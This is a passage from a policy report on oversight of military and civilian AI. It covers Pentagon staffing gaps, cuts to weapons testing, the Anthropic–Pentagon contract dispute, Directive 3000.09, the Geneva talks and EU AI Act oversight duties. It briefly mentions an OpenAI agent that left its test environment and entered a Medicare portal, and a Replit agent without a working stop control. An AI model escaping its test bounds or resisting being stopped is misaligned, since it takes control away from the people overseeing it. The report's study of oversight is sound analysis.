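The CDAO also has little independence as an overseer, and hiring seven people wouldn't change that. It oversees responsible AI, but it also runs GenAI.mil and leads Agent Network. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the department moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who has championed GenAI.mil. A member of the responsible-AI staff who wanted to delay a launch would now have to persuade the people responsible for launching on time. GAO doesn't report that anyone has suppressed such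 a concern, and having builders and reviewers in the same office can help them share knowledge.

### Ten components, one AI use each

GAO's survey covered the five military services, three intelligence and defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI use. These uses included agentic AI and, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), weapons projects for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

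| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Had the component set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | Seven had |
| Would someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
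| Did any requirements for the system match the department's responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |

The tenets are six priorities, including governance, that the deputy secretary set out in May 2021. Four years later, four of the ten systems had no requirements that matched them. Those four weren't necessarily unsafe, since a weapon may have to meet older safety rules that nobody has connected to the tenets. Someone may also still monitor a system when the person answering for it "did not know" whether anyone would watch its outputs, but that answer shows that nobody has made the duty clear.

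In written answers, the Marine Corps said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be, and the Air Force said it could not see enough of the data and algorithms in companies' proprietary models. Both problems are a lack of knowledge, the first of the four conditions for oversight, and more monitoring staff would not fix either one.

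Ten cases are enough to show that these gaps exist in major parts of the department, but not how common they are, as GAO cautions. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. GAO didn't pick them at random, so even that range doesn't apply to the 378.

Components answered the survey between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and almost a year before Agent Network began. GAO updated its case summaries with information up to March 2026, but the survey provides no direct evidence of how the department supervises either system. It describes the oversight in place just before the number of agents rose sharply.

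### Fewer people to test new weapons

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poor testing. Unlike the CDAO, it doesn't build the systems it assesses.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation closed two of the office's directorates, including the one responsible for emerging technologies, and ended contractor support. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026.

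GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors they had to take on more programs, sometimes in fields where they lacked expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, according to GAO. There were about two programs per authorised civilian post before the cut, nearly six when posts were at their lowest, and almost four after some were restored. These ratios exclude military staff and contractors. Some programs left the list for good reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 weapons will reach troops untested.

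For AI, the fast-track programs are probably the larger concern. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a route meant to get new systems into use quickly. Its staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid testing that the law requires. An AI targeting tool is a natural fit for this route because companies can update software far faster than they can build an aircraft. An update can also change how the tool behaves, so testers may need to retest a system several times when in the past they would have tested it and signed it off.

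GAO reported a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report a confirmed case. The office mainly assesses weapon programs, so restoring all its posts would do little for someone using an agent that drafts memos. It would matter more for target recognition and perhaps for Agent Network, if this office conducts the promised "operational evaluation".

Outsiders now have less access to the results. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees say that all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had gone from its website by 31 July. They strongly oppose the cuts and ask Hegseth to reverse them and restore the reports.

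### The department's reasons for speed

Officials argue that caution has dangers too. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, called military AI development a race and said the military couldn't wait five to ten years to bring in something new. Graham reports that in September Stanley responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Stanley had told Congress in May that older weapons programs too often delivered technology that was already obsolete.

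The department also has fewer staff. Jacob Glassman, another senior official, told a conference in April that it had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation scheme while the war with Iran added to its workload. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Glassman describes a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and called the result its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, but the tool plausibly saved it time.

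Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying in similar terms, saying the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The memo on the test office projected savings of $300 million a year.

These arguments are strongest for routine office work and weaker for systems that help commanders choose targets. If an agent drafts a report and a person reads it before sending it, a long central review would be a greater burden than most of the mistakes it prevented. But the need for speed doesn't explain seven empty posts in a department of three million people. The department's own guidance describes responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops will use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it, and by that reasoning the empty posts slow adoption.

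The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations in GAO's October audit, which were to give the coordinating council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. GAO lists both as open, with no completion date. A charter should be easy to write, but it is harder to see how the Pentagon will address the shortage, because officials told GAO that they didn't expect to fill the posts.

The Pentagon has also been slow to act on earlier GAO recommendations about its AI workforce. GAO had recommended that the department set a timeline for identifying who belongs to that workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and in 2024 promised to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. As of May 2026, GAO still counted the recommendations as open, and it has now suggested that Congress order the department to carry them out.

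### How many agents three people could check

A department intelligence security official, who was not directly involved in Agent Network, told a reporter that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is a secondhand account of one unnamed person's view, but a rough calculation supports it.

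Suppose a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year and spends 15 minutes of that on each agent, enough to read its instructions and look at a few results.

| Number of agents | Agents for each of the three filled posts | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (deployed by May 2026) | 20,000 | 9 |
| 103,000 (built by mid-April 2026) | 34,000 | 16 |
| 500,000 (Google-sponsored page) | 167,000 | 78 |

The components are responsible for inspecting each agent. The table shows that the three people at the CDAO, the central office, can only set rules and spot-check. Even 78 reviewers would be a small number for an organisation of this size, but checking an agent once a year would tell them little, because its owner might change it the next day.

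Sampling what agents do would be more practical. In April, staff were running about 180,000 sessions a week. Reviewing a random 1% of them at five minutes each would take 150 hours a week, or about four full-time reviewers. Like random checks on a coding agent, this would be better at measuring problems than preventing them. Agents that influence targeting or legal advice would need much closer attention than random sampling provides.

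### A list of systems and the supervision of each agent

The CDAO's count of 378 AI uses is a kind of register, which the department needs because officials can't supervise systems they don't know about. If they discovered a serious fault in a model, a good register would also help them find the units that rely on it.

But a register doesn't list each agent separately. There were 378 reported uses in February, and two months later staff had built more than 103,000 agents on a single platform. Even if the register had an entry for GenAI.mil, it would show that the platform exists, but not what any of those agents does.

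Giving every agent its own entry would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an officer builds an agent to answer questions about the rules for detaining prisoners and registers its name, purpose and owner. A colleague later adds an outdated manual to its sources, and the officer moves to another post. The entry still describes the agent accurately, but the agent now gives wrong answers and its registered owner has left. Someone would have to read the answers to discover the errors, and would need permission to change the agent or switch it off to fix them.

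A register gives overseers some knowledge of the agents but almost no ability to observe them, control them or intervene in time, which are the other three conditions for oversight. Each agent that matters would also need a named person who can see its work, has the authority to stop it and has enough time set aside to do both. For most office tasks, the obvious choice is the person who built the agent. Someone else should oversee an agent that advises on targets or the law of war, because a builder who misunderstood a rule when writing the instructions would probably misjudge the agent's answers in the same way.

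## Who sets limits on military AI: directive, contract and treaty

A supervisor can stop an agent that misbehaves, but somebody also has to decide which military tasks AI may do. In 2026 an AI company tried to set such limits through a contract. The Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons, and governments in Geneva were discussing a treaty.

### Two limits and a deadline

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (United States District Court, Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic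 a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January then required the department to include "any lawful use" as a term in every contract to buy AI services.

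The dispute came to a head in eight days:

- On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
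- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

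### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
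| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government denied it a required hearing | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | The judge set the measures aside | Claude stays excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the appeals court's two-to-one decision. The majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

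The courts considered Anthropic's control over Claude at different stages. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government also conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court focused on the next version, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber".

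Both points are correct, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, so they would have a chance to notice if it had become less willing to help. Buyers face this risk with any supplier whose product they can't fully inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges worry that Claude is unpredictable and a black box, which is equally true of the models that have replaced it.

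The exclusion remains in force. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

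According to a BBC report of 5 October, relayed by the Korean news site iNews24, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than the planned end of August because so many systems contained it, and had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir is the contractor that had to make the replacement work in Maven, so it had reason to present it as a success.

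### Whether a vendor may refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is that democratically accountable officials should control military operations. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can punish unlawful orders, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this point in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

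*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, raises the practical objection that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. It is unclear exactly what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might also hit a piloted aircraft, and its crew can't wait for lawyers to decide whether the contract covers this. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception. That would be unworkable in a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

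Anthropic's argument rests on its knowledge of Claude. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from how the model behaves, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. An engineer who designed a bridge for cars can refuse to certify it for tanks without claiming authority over the army. Amodei also acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal to sell was not a veto, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and did so within about seven months.

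The engineering argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question that tests could help to answer. On surveillance, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That second argument is about what the law should be, and an elected legislature has a much better claim to settle it than a company does.

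A company can still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, even if the government has the right to do it. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the legal problem began when the government used other powers to punish Anthropic for its refusal and its criticism. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, feared that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. If suppliers come to believe this, the people who know most about how the Pentagon's models fail may tell it less.

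### What a contract can enforce on a classified network

The two sides fought over a term that Anthropic had almost no way to enforce. Lin's order describes three layers of protection on the ordinary version of Claude. They work differently on Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

| Layer | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training that shapes what the model will do | Anthropic builds it in | Anthropic builds it in before delivery |
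| Software that watches for harmful use | It can alert Anthropic and sometimes intervene | It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can combine it with monitoring | It is only a promise, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts |

Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach only from the customer, a contractor or the press. Something like this happened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and media reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software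 working. A supplier may therefore alarm its customer by asking how the military uses its model, even though it can't know whether anyone is keeping to the terms without asking.

If Anthropic discovered a breach, it could end the agreement, withhold its next model or seek damages. None of these would stop the model already running on the network, and under US law government contractors can generally win money but not a court order to halt an operation.

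Training is harder to evade, because refusals trained into a model stay with it on any network. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. Lin's order describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary version of Claude and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

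But training a model is a poor way to enforce a limit on autonomous warfare. Suppose a user asks the model to rank ten vehicles by the threat they pose. The model receives the same request whether an analyst will study the ranking or a drone will fire at the first vehicle on it. The contract limits what the customer does with the answer, and only the customer can see that.

### Directive 3000.09

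A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law and to the Pentagon's own rules. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Hegseth's January 2026 memo changed the terms of AI contracts but did not reissue the directive.

Under the 2023 text, the military must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it need not keep a human in the loop. US officials told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. An officer who switches on a missile-defence system, knowing what it will fire at and where, may have exercised enough judgement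 without approving individual shots.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials have to review most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, that:

- the design allows the appropriate human judgement
- the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions
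- realistic tests show that it works as expected, and the design keeps failures rare and limits their consequences
- lawyers have reviewed it under the law of war.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack while an operator watches, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review, but not the legal part, when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines.

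The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but it must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days. Congress also requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

### How a system that recommends targets stays outside the review

A decision-support system like Maven can influence who dies without ever meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon. The classification works roughly like this:

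1. Is it a weapon system? Software that displays a ranked list of targets carries no explosives and launches nothing. If the military treats it as an information system, the directive does not apply to it.
2. Suppose the military treats the software as part of a weapon, because a user can send a strike order from the same screen. Can the combined system select and engage targets without further human action? A person still has to choose the target, so the answer is no.
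3. The combined system is therefore semi-autonomous at most. The directive's definition of that category expressly lets the machine find, track and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator, as long as the operator makes the selection.
4. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review.

Each step is reasonable, but the outcome depends on how often the person notices a mistake, which the classification leaves out. Suppose that software identifies 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. An autonomous weapon would attack all 20. If a person approves each strike and catches 90% of the errors, two wrong strikes remain. If that person does no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous computer commands, about 17 remain. Targeting staff are trained specialists and should do better than those testers, but the directive requires senior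 officials to review only the autonomous weapon and exempts both systems in which a person approves each strike.

The line between weapons and decision-support systems is useful because it is easy to apply. Without it, the Pentagon might need senior approval for every map, satellite feed and spreadsheet that helps a commander. Software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war, including the duty to verify targets that applied at Minab.

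The duty to verify targets applies to each attack, while a senior review takes place before anyone uses the system. At that stage, officials could ask whether the screen shows how old the evidence is, or how many wrong targets human reviewers approved in trials. They could extend the review to software that nominates particular people or places for attack, but not to maps and spreadsheets.

Anthropic's contract had the same gap. Claude was one of the models in Maven, and the contract's limit on lethal autonomous warfare did not stop the military from using it to help people decide faster, because a person still ordered each strike. The military was already using Claude this way when it and Anthropic disagreed over uses in which no person would decide.

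### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support.

In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the result would be binding. The group's chair revised the draft, called the "rolling text", as the talks went on. It broadly describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks.

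Many governments want to divide autonomous weapons into two tiers. They would prohibit any weapon that cannot be used in line with the law of war, for example because nobody can predict or limit its effects, and regulate the rest. A drone that searches a city for a week and attacks anyone it classifies as a fighter would probably be prohibited. A gun that defends a harbour against incoming missiles would be regulated, with limits on its targets, area and operating time and a way for people to switch it off. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

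The main positions differ on whether new law is needed and how much it should cover:

- Most governments that have taken a position want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from a campaign for such a treaty, counted 98 halfway through the November conference.
- The United States has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and has preferred non-binding good practice. It also prefers the phrase "human judgment" to "human control", since a commander can exercise judgement before a weapon acts without controlling it afterwards.
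- Russia also considers existing law sufficient and opposes new binding rules.
- China has supported a ban, but on a narrow class of weapons that kill, cannot be stopped once started and change their behaviour by learning. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict little.

The convention's members met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) described the text in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* as a possible basis for a future instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, at the end, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russia and the United States.

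The meeting ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the experts will continue until 2028, and the members left them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Moving from "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument" is a small step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the convention's membership at 128 states. If all 98 supporters belong to it, about 77% of the members wanted binding rules but did not get a mandate to negotiate them.

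The case for continuing by consensus is that a treaty matters most if the countries building these weapons join it. Those who want to leave the CCW can point to the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing governments negotiated elsewhere after CCW talks failed to produce them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind most of the world and put some pressure on the rest, but it would not bind the American commanders who use Maven.

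The rolling text might not cover Maven even if governments were bound by it because, like the Pentagon's directive, it is about systems that attack without human intervention. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her criticism of the outcome, but governments would have to widen the text considerably to regulate that use of AI.

### Who is bound, who can check, and what follows a breach

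| | Directive 3000.09 | Contract term | CCW protocol, if governments agree one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The US military and the Pentagon's civilian staff | The organisations that sign | The states that consent to it |
| Who can change it | The Pentagon's leaders | Both parties, or the customer by choosing another supplier | The member states, by consensus |
| Who can verify compliance | Pentagon officials, plus Congress and its auditors where they get access | Mainly the customer, on a classified network | Unsettled, and the CCW has no inspectors |
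| What happens on breach | Discipline or withdrawn approval, at the Pentagon's discretion | Termination, damages or no further models | Mostly complaints between governments |
| Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | No senior review | Only if the wording includes it | Not under the current drafts |

Under a directive or a contract, the organisation being limited also holds most of the evidence about whether it complied. GAO's audit found gaps in the Pentagon's checks on its own AI.

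Verifying a treaty would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human order may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the need for an order. Inspectors would need records of who approved each attack, and armies regard those records as secret. Regulators can enforce the EU's AI Act with large fines, but the act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

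A statute would address several of these objections. Congress could require human approval for specified uses of force, or set minimum checks for software that proposes targets. Those rules would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and they would come from elected representatives, as Hegseth and Blanche say military limits should. Committee members and cleared auditors can also examine classified programs, which Anthropic could not. But Congress would still have to pass the law, probably over the objections of a president who could veto it, and the Pentagon would still control much of what the auditors see.

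## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight and what it leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires human oversight of some AI systems, though not military ones. Whether the Act requires someone to supervise an agent depends mainly on what the agent is for. The same agent can therefore be subject to detailed oversight duties when it is used for recruitment and almost none when it is used for another purpose.

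### How the Act assigns duties

The Act distinguishes three roles. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, a system provider builds a product on a model, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. A company can have more than one role, as Anthropic does when it builds Claude Code on its own model.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some other systems, including chatbots, must meet transparency rules, and the rest face few obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

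The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers usually classify their own systems, and most systems don't need a regulator's approval before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The Act was not yet final then, so the share may be smaller now.

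### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. It lists five things the supervisor must be able to do (European Commission, *Article 14*). The examples below apply them to an agent that ranks job applicants.

| The supervisor must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent often misjudges foreign qualifications |
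| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank can make a weak application look strong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position among the applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the agent ranked last |
| Intervene or stop the system | Halt the agent before it sends rejections |

The list covers all four of Passi and Singh's conditions for oversight. It is weakest on automation bias, because the supervisor only has to be able to "remain aware" of it. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid was fallible and still followed its wrong advice. Hiding the agent's ranking until the recruiter has formed a first opinion would probably help more than a warning. A provider may build that in, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

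Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. If each misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller than that. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

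### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. It must keep any of the system's logs that it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers about the system before using it.

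These duties would fill some of the gaps in earlier cases. Three of the ten Pentagon components that GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs, and a deployer bound by Article 26 could not lawfully leave that undecided.

But Article 26 sets no limit on a supervisor's workload. Suppose an employer gives a trained recruiter ten hours to check an agent's assessments of 2,000 applicants, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The recruiter has the competence and authority that Article 26 requires. The article also requires "necessary support", but whether that includes enough time is open to interpretation. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

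Gardhouse and colleagues see a larger gap. Article 14 lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but they find no clear duty on the deployer to implement them. The text also supports a stricter reading. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and leaves them free to organise their resources when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A court could conclude that the deployer must implement those measures but can choose how.

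### One agent in three settings

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads documents, compares them and sends emails.

Using an AI agent to screen job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, and the Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the category broadly, treating the analysis and filtering of applications as one continuous high-risk activity. An employer therefore probably couldn't avoid the rules by having the agent only summarise applications if those summaries determine who gets an interview.

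Another customer uses the agent as a general office assistant, to summarise reports and arrange meetings. This use is usually not high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply. Most coding agents aren't high-risk either. Even if Jason Lemkin had been working in Europe with the high-risk rules in force, Article 14 would not have required Replit to give him a working stop control.

An office assistant can become a high-risk system without any change to its software. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* describes a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Under the amended Act, a customer that changes the intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The customer must then meet Article 14's design requirements for software it didn't build. The original provider must provide documents, information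 about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

A provider can't always avoid responsibility with a disclaimer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A company that advertises its assistant to recruiters but forbids hiring decisions in the small print would still be providing a high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

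In the third setting, a laboratory or an army, the agent may fall outside the Act altogether. The Act does not apply to systems and models that somebody builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An agent that a university builds only to analyse its own fruit-fly videos would be exempt. Claude Code and Codex, which the laboratory in Passi and Singh's study used, would not be exempt, because their developers built them for general use. The high-risk duties still would not apply to them in that laboratory, because analysing how flies walk is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

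A research tool can also lose its exemption. If a university builds an agent to study bias in hiring and later sells it to employers, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it sells its fruit-fly agent to a company for ordinary quality control, research is no longer the agent's sole purpose and the Act applies, though probably without the high-risk duties.

A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before an AI system or model reaches the market, but it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". It is unclear whether the exemption covers an agent that leaves its test environment by accident, as OpenAI's did when it entered the Medicare portal. Soares (2026) found in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts disagree about how far regulators' powers extend when an unreleased model affects a real system. The Commission told Soares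 that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

The military exemption covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company uses them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reasons, which include the EU treaties and the role of international law in military matters. Member states keep responsibility for their own national security, which limited what the EU could regulate. The Act therefore requires a trained supervisor for an agent that ranks job applicants but not for one that ranks military targets.

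The word "exclusively" matters when an agent has two uses. If an army and a police force use the same agent, only the army's use is exempt. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. Counter-terrorism can be both, and a government that wants fewer duties has a reason to call it national security.

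### High-risk duties from December 2027

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed both dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
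| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for systems that interact with people, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

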